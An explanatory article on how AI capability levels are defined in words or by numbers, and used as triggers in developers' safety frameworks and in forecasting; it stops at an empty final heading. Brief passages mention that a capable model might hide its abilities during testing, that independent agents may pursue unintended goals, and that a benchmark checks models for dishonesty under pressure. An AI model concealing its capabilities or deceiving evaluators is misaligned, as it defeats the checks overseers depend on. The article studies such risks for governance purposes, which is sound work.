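# Qualitative and quantitative levels of AI capability in forecasting and governance

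## What a capability level is and the forms it can take

A capability level is a named stage in what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. "Can hold a conversation" is one stage, and "can do the work of a whole organization" is a much later one. Forecasters use capability levels to state what they expect AI to be able to do and by when. AI developers and governments use them to decide in advance which systems need extra care.

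A qualitative level is a description in words, and people judge whether a system fits it. A system reaches a quantitative level when a measured quantity passes a cut-off value. A combined level has a description, numerical indicators and a stated rule that links the two. Researchers and companies disagree about which kind works better, and the disagreement matters in practice because developers now base decisions about training and release on such levels.

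### Levels, thresholds and triggers

A threshold is the point at which a level counts as reached. For a quantitative level, this is the cut-off. For a qualitative level, it is the point at which assessors agree that the description fits, which can be much harder to locate. A trigger is a threshold to which someone has attached a duty or a safeguard. For example, four metres on a river gauge is a threshold, and it is also a trigger if the town has agreed to evacuate the lower streets when the water reaches that height.

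Safety frameworks are published policies in which developers state which capabilities call for which safeguards. They rely on triggers, which use capability as a proxy for risk. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes how triggers work. A company first names the capability levels at which it might be too dangerous to continue developing or releasing a system without further protection. It then commits to adding safeguards if a system reaches one of those levels, or to halting further development and release if the safeguards look insufficient.

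A company could also set its limits on risk directly, or on something further removed from risk than capability is. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, compares the options. A risk threshold limits the estimated harm itself, usually as a probability and a magnitude, such as deaths or economic damage. Aviation regulators work this way, with an accepted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they can draw on accident data and well-understood failure modes. AI developers have little of either, so the Forum considers risk thresholds hard to put into practice for now.

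A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model. Anyone with the records can check it, and more computation has so far tended to bring more capability. But with better algorithms, a smaller training run can still produce a dangerous system, and not every large run does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

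The Forum finds that capability thresholds are the most common type in safety frameworks, and gives the example of a system that provides clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Such a threshold is more closely tied to harm than one based on the amount of computation, and easier to assess than one based on the probability of disaster. But it may not account for how people will use the system after release, which affects how much damage the capability can do.

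A level also describes what a system can do, which may be well ahead of how people use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when it affects society. So a researcher who expects a capability by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs from it until 2045 may both be right.

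### Four forms, from words to numbers

The least measured form is a **bare description**, which names an ability and leaves the reader to picture it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, drew up a scale close to this form in 2024. Bloomberg reproduced the company's document, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five stages:

- chatbots, with conversational language
- reasoners, with human-level problem-solving
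- agents, which can take actions
- innovators, which can aid in invention
- organizations, which can do the work of an organization

PYMNTS reported that OpenAI believed at the time that it had reached the chatbot stage and was approaching the reasoner stage. The scale is easy to remember and requires no test, but it leaves much undefined. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, yet none of the five stages is called AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale.

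The entry for reasoners already includes a **human comparison**, which describes capability relative to what people can do. In the version PYMNTS relayed, the comparison is with a person who has a doctorate. The difficulty of reaching a level depends on which people are chosen. Surveys of AI researchers often use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Other forecasters ask about a system that matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a far higher bar, though both definitions sound like "human level". Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework grades performance along with generality and autonomy. Testers can measure how systems compare with people by giving both the same tasks, but Sarma and colleagues warn that the human side of such comparisons often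 lacks rigour.

With a **test cut-off**, a system reaches the level by scoring above a fixed value on a test or index. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Over time, systems' scores on a benchmark become too close together to distinguish the systems, which researchers call saturation. MMLU, a set of exam-style questions across 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many later models scored in the high 80s.

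Two other measures are meant to avoid the ceiling of a single test. A time horizon is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In December 2025 the evaluation organisation METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model a single score fitted to results on many benchmarks.

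All these scores depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model that fails with a plain prompt may pass when given a debugger and fifty attempts. A cut-off score therefore only partly defines a capability level if the elicitation method isn't stated.

The last form is a **non-task cut-off**, a limit on a quantity that is not about tasks. The familiar example is training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites the European Union's AI Act, which uses a figure of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Another example is log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token (a fragment of text) in writing or code it has not seen before, where a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as a shared measure for the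 industry, according to Mint's *Explained*.

### One capability in four wordings

Most developers of advanced AI worry about its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The table describes this capability in each of the four forms. The wordings and figures are illustrative, except for the log-perplexity of 0.8, which comes from OpenAI.

| Form | How a framework might word the level | What an assessor needs |
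|---|---|---|
| Bare description | The system can find and exploit serious flaws in software. | A view of what "serious" covers |
| Human comparison | Working alone, the system finds and exploits serious flaws in well-defended software as reliably as an experienced professional. | Knowledge of what such professionals achieve |
| Test cut-off | The system completes 60% of a fixed set of 200 exploitation tasks, with standard tools and five attempts at each. | The tasks and the system |
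| Non-task cut-off | The model's log-perplexity on an agreed set of unseen text and code is below 0.8. | The text and the model |

The bare description covers every route to the harm, including attacks that no tester has thought of. But two assessors could disagree about whether a particular result counts, such as a system breaking into a hobbyist's web server on its fortieth attempt. Pistillo relays the complaint that observers could reasonably differ over "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase in OpenAI's 2023 framework about help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons.

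Defining a level by comparison with professionals leaves less room for dispute and gives some idea of the consequences, since anyone with access to the system would have something like an expert at their disposal. The comparison works badly for systems whose mix of strengths and weaknesses has no obvious human counterpart. For example, a system that finds a thousand simple flaws overnight but never a difficult one might do more damage than one expert while falling short of the level.

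The test cut-off adds repeatability, because two laboratories using the same tasks, tools and number of attempts should get roughly the same score. But the score doesn't measure anything beyond the 200 tasks, such as whether the system could get into a hospital's network while defenders are watching. It can also rise without any gain in capability if the tasks or their solutions have leaked into the training data. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that its training data had included the test.

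A capability level defined by log-perplexity doesn't mention software flaws, but developers can measure it during training, before anyone has built a hacking test. The link to hacking comes from experience. OpenAI has seen "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity emerge below 0.8, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have taken this for granted beforehand, so 0.8 became meaningful only after someone had examined what the models could do. Pachocki also concedes, in passages quoted by Mint, that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases capability without lowering log-perplexity. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into computers while its log-perplexity stayed the same.

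### What the numbers can bear

Arithmetic on numbered levels is not always meaningful. The standard explanation comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted scales into four types in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), according to how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and one can swap them freely. An ordinal scale, such as exam grades, gives only the order. Suppose one student gets an A and a C, and another gets two Bs. If an A is worth 10 points, a B 5 and a C 1, the first student has the better average, 5.5 against 5. If a B is worth 8 points instead, the second student has the better average, 8 against 5.5. Both codings respect the order of the grades, so the grades alone don't determine which student has the better average.

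On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is a convention. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the first is no longer double the second. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Kelvin is a ratio scale, and in kelvins the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, a difference of about 3.5%.

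OpenAI's five stages are ordinal at best, since nothing in the list implies that the step from chatbots to reasoners is as large as the step from agents to innovators. Training compute is on a ratio scale, but only as a count of operations, so doubling the compute does not mean doubling the ability. Test scores are harder to classify. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a later summary of the scheme, lists raw scores as ordinal, and Stevens wrote that intelligence tests use ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales". Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject the whole scheme. Percentages, the usual way to report benchmark results, fit none of the four types well because they stop at 0 and 100.

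A threshold only requires capability levels to be ordered, because an assessor just has to know whether a system is above or below it. Extending a trend to predict when a system will cross the threshold also assumes that steps at different points on the scale are comparable.

### What forecasts and triggers demand

Capability levels are used mainly in forecasting and governance, which have different requirements. A forecaster needs an event that people will later agree has happened. Forecasting platforms therefore write resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding how a question came out. "Reaching AGI" is too vague to judge, so the platforms replace it with concrete, checkable conditions. Sarma and colleagues point out that these conditions are narrower than what most people mean by AGI and therefore easier to meet, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier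 than those of surveys with broader definitions.

A trigger has to fire while there is still time to act. The Frontier Model Forum notes that protection against biological and advanced cyber risks may take significant resources and lead time to prepare, so an unmistakable event can easily come too late. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this problem affects a trigger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for AI systems that do AI research. One condition is that a model already does such research better than the best humans. The other is a fivefold speed-up in progress that lasts several months. The post estimates that if "several" means six, the field will have made roughly three years' worth of ordinary progress before the trigger fires.

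Most real frameworks fall somewhere between a purely verbal description and a pure number. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes that regulators use compute to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, and capability tests to help determine which safeguards those models need. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their plans when AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own or have "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. Even with the 50% figure, someone has to judge how much automation is substantial.

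## The case for levels described in words

Most AI developers with a published safety framework build it mainly around descriptions of what a dangerous model could do, and leave people to decide whether a particular model fits. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic are exceptions because they rely more heavily on benchmark scores to assess their models.

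Defenders of levels described in words argue from what a level is for. A health ministry worried about engineered pathogens wants to know whether a model could help someone make one. A score of 60% on a set of biology questions matters to the ministry only as evidence on that question. A description specifies the ability itself, so it still applies when testers replace a saturated benchmark.

A description also lets assessors weigh conflicting evidence. Suppose a model fails most of a set of hacking tasks, yet specialists use it to break into a well-guarded test network in an afternoon. If the level is defined by a cut-off score on those tasks, the model falls below it. Assessors working from a description can ask why the results differ. They may find that the task set barred a tool the specialists used, and give the break-in more weight because it is closer to what a criminal would do.

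Levels for some abilities can only be described in words until someone builds good tests for them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the PISA school tests, notes that language and vision have decades of AI benchmarks, while social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments.

### Levels of AGI

One of the most cited scales of this kind is Levels of AGI, from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, developed it after reviewing nine existing definitions of AGI. One defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but doesn't specify which tasks or which people. OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, may miss abilities with no clear market price, such as emotional intelligence. It also seems to require companies to deploy a system before anyone can judge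 its value. Morris and colleagues decided to grade systems by what they can do, regardless of how they work or whether anyone has deployed them.

The scale by Morris and colleagues has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it does that well. The table lists the performance levels, with systems they placed at each level.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
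|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None at the time |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None at the time |
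| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None at the time |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None at the time |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating depends on how it does on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, and so rated them Emerging overall.

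Autonomy has a separate scale because people can choose how much to let a system do alone. The scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work, to an agent that acts independently. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy workable but doesn't require them. A hospital could own an Expert-level general system and have its doctors only consult it. The doctors might trust it too much, but the hospital would face less of the risk that Morris and colleagues associate with independent agents, such as the risk that a system pursues goals nobody intended.

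Morris and colleagues chose not to attach a benchmark to the levels. They thought the job too complex for one team and wanted people from other organizations and disciplines to help choose the tasks. They also wanted tasks that people value in real life, including some so open-ended that a person would have to judge the result. Since nobody can list everything a general system might do, they proposed a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They did not set a pass mark either, but expected it to be very high and probably below 100%.

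When a level is defined as being able to do the tasks that people can typically do, it is easier to show that a system has not reached it than that it has. A sceptic only needs to find some of these tasks that the system can't do, while someone who believes the system has reached the level has no agreed point at which to stop testing.

### What the percentiles leave open

A threshold such as "at least the 90th percentile" can be applied only after someone chooses a task and a group of people who have done it. Suppose a system translates French contracts into English better than 92% of bilingual adults and better than 40% of professional legal translators. It is Expert by the first comparison and below Competent by the second, although both groups have the relevant skill. With poems instead of contracts, both percentages would probably change. To give the system a general rating, someone must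 also decide how many tasks count as "most", and whether the ability to learn a new skill counts as one task among hundreds or is a requirement.

Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, is at the Expert level because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But their definition calls for a comparison with people who have the skill, and DALL-E 2 might have done much worse against working illustrators.

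Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, assessed how well several definitions of AGI would let independent people settle whether a system counts as AGI. Levels of AGI scored high for requiring breadth and for stating the role of autonomy precisely. It scored "partial" on whether it can be turned into a test whose outcome competent people would accept, since DeepMind had described a future benchmark without supplying one. It also scored "partial" on how precisely it specifies the comparison group, and on whether its meaning will stay stable, given that DeepMind has no set procedure for revising the levels.

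*A Definition of AGI* (2025) is easier to test than definitions that don't specify the tasks or the people AI is compared with. It sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, across ten domains taken from a psychological theory of human abilities. Using tests adapted from human psychology, it scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Aguilera Briones cautions that the tests' long record with people doesn't establish that they measure the same abilities in a machine.

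The marks also depend on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones scored definitions as standards for a public yes-or-no verdict, and accepts that people who only need a shared vocabulary can tolerate more vagueness. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, but they also hoped for clear criteria that regulators could use, and the partial marks matter for that purpose.

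Google DeepMind has since worked on the missing measurements in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes three of the people behind Levels of AGI. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

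Under their protocol, testers give a system private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the testers then calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, which can show that a system has excellent reasoning but poor memory, where an average would hide the difference. Burnell and colleagues also want testers to report the uncertainty in each figure, partly because the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

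Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whereas Levels of AGI compares them with adults skilled at the task. A system could beat 90% of the new sample at a kind of problem solving that engineers do daily and still fall below the average engineer, so readers cannot convert one of these profiles directly into a Levels of AGI rating.

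The protocol also lacks many of the tests it needs. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the three profiles they publish are for hypothetical systems. This gives some support to the case for descriptions, because DeepMind would still have no scale if it had waited for the tests. But without them, a general rating on the scale depends largely on judgement.

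### The OECD's indicators

The OECD has tried to organize that judgement with its AI Capability Indicators (2025), which cover nine domains. Three of them, robotics, vision and object handling, concern seeing and acting in the physical world. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (grouped with metacognition), and a domain that combines memory, learning and knowledge.

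Each domain has a scale of five levels, each with a short description of what AI at that level can do accurately and consistently. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search. Level 5 means that AI can simulate every aspect of the human ability. Each step up marks a difference in kind, so a higher score on the same sort of task does not by itself move AI up a level.

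A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024. The experts placed AI at the highest level at which it performed robustly and reliably. They could often consult standard benchmarks for the middle levels, and they also used competitions and studies of individual systems. They had no solid measurements for many of the upper levels and made estimates instead. A placement describes the state of the art as a whole, so a particular system may lack some of the abilities at that level.

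The OECD criticizes DeepMind's top level, "outperforms 100% of humans", as abstract and hard to measure. But some of the OECD's own scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a level 3 in one domain may be a harder standard than a level 3 in another. The OECD lists this inconsistency among the things it needs to clarify.

The experts finalized their ratings in November 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-5. The descriptions are still usable, but the placements are out of date. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts on abilities that public benchmarks don't cover. It also planned to start developing tests in 2027 for levels that lack them. It has since compared AI's capabilities with the requirements of occupations in the same nine domains, as Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports.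 Jobs with a small gap are more exposed to current AI, though the OECD stresses that this is not a prediction of job losses. These comparisons go out of date when the ratings do, so the OECD needs experts to keep updating the ratings.

### From a threat to a verdict at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the company's safety policy, sets out each step from the original threat to a decision about a particular model. It covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI.

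Meta uses what the Frontier Model Forum calls outcome-based thresholds. The developer first names outcomes it considers intolerable, then works out how a model could help cause them. Meta does this in workshops with its own staff and, where appropriate, outside specialists, including government officials for some risks. Participants distinguish between states and other attackers, and between people with high and low skill. For each scenario, they identify the capabilities that would make it possible.

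Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out one of these scenarios, and it uses three risk ratings: critical, high, and moderate or lower.

Staff then use test results to decide where to look more closely. They compare a new model with similar ones throughout development and watch for the capabilities that the scenarios require. For instance, once a model reaches a certain level of coding ability, they typically test whether it poses cybersecurity risks. They may also commission red teaming, in which specialists try to make the model cause harm, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. To find the upper limit of the risk, they usually test a version without safety protections and give it the tools that users would have.

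Meta says that "we do not have a fixed set of evaluations" for every model because the science of testing is young and the right tests change as models improve. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, consider the evidence and assign the risk threshold, which determines the protections the model needs. Staff add those protections and assess the remaining risk. One of the two executives then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires further protections. Meta promises to publish a report on each release with the evidence and its reasons.

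This process can respond to a danger that no existing test covers, but an outsider with all the test results still couldn't work out the verdict. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same trade-off across the industry. Phrases such as "as appropriate" let companies adapt to new evidence but make it hard for others to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

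Small changes of wording can greatly change which models reach a level. In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticized the word "uniquely" as unclear. On a strict reading, a model that gave detailed help with a cyberattack would not meet the threshold if a rival's model could give the same help. "Substantially contribute" avoids this problem because a model can contribute a great deal without being the only source of help, though assessors must still decide how much is substantial.

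### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice, between rules and standards. A rule sets out in advance what people may do, such as drive at no more than 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was excessive on that road in that weather. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

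Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers have to study the conduct and draw the line before any case arises. Standards cost more to apply, because people, their lawyers and the courts have to work out what the words mean in each case. The better choice therefore depends on how often people will apply the law. If a rule costs *R* more to write, and a standard costs *A* more each time someone applies it, the rule becomes cheaper overall once people have applied the law more than *R*/*A* times. For an AI capability level, if building and validating a test costs $2 million more than writing a description, and each verdict based on the description needs an extra $200,000 of expert time, the test breaks even at ten models.

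Standards work better when cases are rare and varied. If only a few models a year come near a dangerous capability, and each has different tools and weaknesses, a developer could spend heavily on a test that it hardly uses. The problem is worse if the test saturates after four models, because the developer then has to pay for a new one long before the first has saved as much as it cost.

Rules work better when cases are frequent and similar. Developers may assess models more often than they release them. For example, *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) reports that the first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to evaluate a model each time its training compute grew fourfold. Rerunning an automated test costs little, while a panel of experts costs roughly as much the fifth time as the first.

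Rules also help people plan. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires. Under a standard, they have to predict what someone will decide later. A developer choosing in March how much to spend on security for a model due in September would benefit from knowing exactly which result will require that security.

Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule can be as detailed as its writers are willing to make it. Some complaints that a cut-off ignores context apply only to crude cut-offs, and a developer could set different cut-offs for skilled and unskilled attackers. That would make the rule harder to write, and it only works for contexts the developer has thought of in advance.

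### When assessors disagree

The main objection to levels in words is that two competent evaluators may read the same description differently. Kasirzadeh treats Anthropic's safety levels as an attempt to measure the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. The levels are valid if they reflect that risk accurately and reliable if different evaluators classify the same system in the same way, so a description could capture the right danger and still be unreliable.

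There is little direct evidence on how often assessors of AI capability agree. Aguilera Briones scored the AGI definitions alone and lists a comparison between several raters as future work. The OECD involved dozens of experts, but a single placement for each domain doesn't show how closely they agreed.

Researchers could find out by asking two assessors to judge the same models independently. They would need to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose each assessor decides that 4 out of 20 models have reached a level, and the two give the same verdict on 16 of the 20. That is 80% agreement, but two people who each picked four models at random would be expected to agree on 68%, because 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, shows how much of the possible improvement over chance the assessors achieved:

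κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figure is low because the assessors disagreed about the models that matter most. Six models had reached the level according to at least one assessor, but only two according to both.

Defenders of descriptions can reply that a number also depends on judgement, since someone had to choose it. Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh asks why the line should be at one number of deaths rather than another, and warns that a company could argue for a higher figure to escape stricter oversight. This is a fair point, but people can argue about a cut-off once, before they know how a particular model has performed, whereas assessors using a description may repeat the argument for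 every model.

Assessors can also reduce disagreement without replacing words with numbers. Stelling and colleagues criticize thresholds that use terms such as "severe" without measurable conditions, "quantitative or qualitative". A company could replace "severe disruption" with "disruption that closes several hospitals for a week", which leaves much less to interpretation. Publishing the reasons for each verdict also helps. When courts explain how they applied a standard, later courts can follow the decision, and Kaplow noted that precedents can gradually turn a standard into something closer to a rule. Meta's reports could make "substantially contribute" more precise in the same way if its executives treat earlier verdicts as binding.

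Assessors will still disagree about some models, and a framework can state in advance how to handle those cases. The cautious choice is to treat a model as having reached the level if either assessor thinks it has. In the example of the 20 models, six would need safeguards under this rule, compared with two if both assessors had to agree.

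## The case for levels set by numbers

Two assessors may disagree about whether an AI system fits the description of a capability level, even if both read the description reasonably. If the level is instead a score of 60% on a fixed set of tasks, an assessor who doubts the result can run the tasks again. People who favour quantitative levels want developers and governments to settle more safety decisions this way.

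Supporters of numerical levels argue mainly that they make companies' promises easier to check. An outsider can rarely prove that a company broke a promise to add security once a model "substantially" helps attackers. If the company had promised extra security at a score of 60% on a set of tasks, anyone with access to the model and the tasks could check whether the model had reached that score. A regulator could also compare ten companies' models on one scale instead of interpreting ten descriptions.

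A level set by a number can also give people time to prepare. If the level is 60% and a developer's last three models scored 35%, 42% and 50%, the developer can see that the next one may pass it and start work now on the security it requires. Rivals and regulators can make the same calculation, and everyone knows beforehand what the developer has to do once a model passes.

Some lawmakers have moved towards this view. METR reports that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and vague wording makes that harder to settle.

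### Twelve frameworks marked against older industries

Stelling and colleagues from SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers with risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. They drew up 65 weighted criteria in four groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Each group counts equally towards the total score.

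Each company received a mark from 0 to 100% on each criterion. A framework gets 0% for not mentioning the topic, 25% for addressing it in part, and 50% for describing a structured approach with important gaps. Wording such as "we will" earns a higher mark than "we may consider". Two researchers divided the first round of marking between them, and two others reviewed all 780 marks for consistency.

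The criteria allow a company to describe its overall tolerance for risk in words, for example as a scenario it would not accept. They also call for paired quantitative indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. For example, a company might decide that once a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, its filters must block 99% of test requests for help with hacking. If the filters fall short, the company should pause development or release until they meet that threshold.

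The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Companies could therefore improve their scores a great deal by using language their competitors have already published.

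Companies could gain least by copying each other's commitments in risk analysis, the group that includes thresholds and indicators. The median score there was 17%, and a company that combined the best commitments would score only 39%, the lowest such figure of the four groups. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

The two companies in this group that rely most on benchmark scores, xAI and Magic, received 21% and 14%, lower than the 27% for Meta, which defines its levels in words. Stelling and colleagues want a company to justify each threshold by explaining how the harm would happen and why the safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Without that explanation, a precise threshold may still be in the wrong place.

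Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their own marks have a similar weakness. They recorded whether a commitment was present, so a company could score well on thresholds that were too high to catch a dangerous model. The marks also depend on judgement, since two careful readers could differ over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. AI Lab Watch also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but it gave Meta 5% where Stelling and colleagues gave 21%. They attribute the difference to marking only written commitments, while other assessors also counted work such as published safety research. They published the reasoning behind every mark, so a reader who disagrees with some of them can change those and recalculate the total.

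### Numbers for the risk itself

Some critics want developers to go further and estimate the probability of disaster. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines five frameworks from 2023 to 2025. It appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose authors speak for themselves, not for the institute. The three believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, and they invite developers who disagree to quantify their beliefs publicly so that others can criticize them.

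A framework, in their view, should lead to estimates of four things:

- the chance that the company fails to anticipate a dangerous capability
- the chance that it fails to detect one
- the chance that it cannot provide adequate protection
- the risk that remains after all available protections

None of the five frameworks had a process for producing such estimates, or stated how much remaining risk the company would accept.

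Suppose a company estimates a 20% chance that its next model has a certain dangerous ability, a 10% chance that its tests would miss the ability, and a 5% chance that a missed ability would lead to catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. A critic who thinks the tests would miss half of such abilities can replace 0.1 with 0.5 and get five in a thousand. Using numbers lets the company and the critic see that they disagree about the tests.

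Collman and colleagues say that sound practice is to "put a number on your uncertainty, even if that number is itself a guess", and to update it later. This is their answer to the usual objection that developers lack the accident records to support such figures. As an example, they say NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt. They also object to Anthropic leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it was not well enough understood. They argue that a good reason to leave it out would have been a supported claim that the risk was below some percentage.

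An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred is a poor basis for an automatic trigger. It is more useful for exposing assumptions, which is Collman and colleagues' main aim.

Collman and colleagues are much less enthusiastic about capability cut-offs. A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because later users may find better ways to draw out its abilities, and a sufficiently capable model might hide them. If the cut-off is 60% and a model scores 55%, the company knows only that the model can score at least 55%. They would want the company to publish its estimate of the chance that the true figure is higher.

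### Benchmark cut-offs at Magic and xAI

Magic, which develops AI for writing software, published its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024. Under the policy, if one of Magic's models scored above 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems, at the end of a training run, the company would have to put a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities in place before developing the model much further or releasing it. The best public model that Magic listed at the time scored just under 49%.

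The score therefore determined when Magic would start looking for dangerous capabilities, which the policy described in words. For biological weapons, METR quotes a level at which a non-expert with the model's help "can synthesize a viable pandemic agent".

By mid-2025, leading models from several developers scored around 70% or higher on LiveCodeBench. Magic had chosen a threshold of 50% to identify models that might be more capable than any already public, and within a year the threshold no longer did this. LiveCodeBench also keeps adding new problems, so models are less able to score well by having seen the answers. But as the problems change, a score of 50% may become harder or easier to reach from one year to the next.

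xAI's cut-offs lasted an even shorter time. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework came out in August without them.

The final version still has numbers, but they measure how a model behaves. xAI required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it appears to believe. A model could become far more capable and still meet both requirements.

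xAI released the model despite the numbers in the draft, but those numbers allowed outsiders to discover that it had passed the thresholds and that the company had then dropped them. With a threshold such as "substantially contributes to a cyberattack", xAI could have kept the wording and decided that Grok 4 fell short of it, and outsiders would have found that decision much harder to dispute.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

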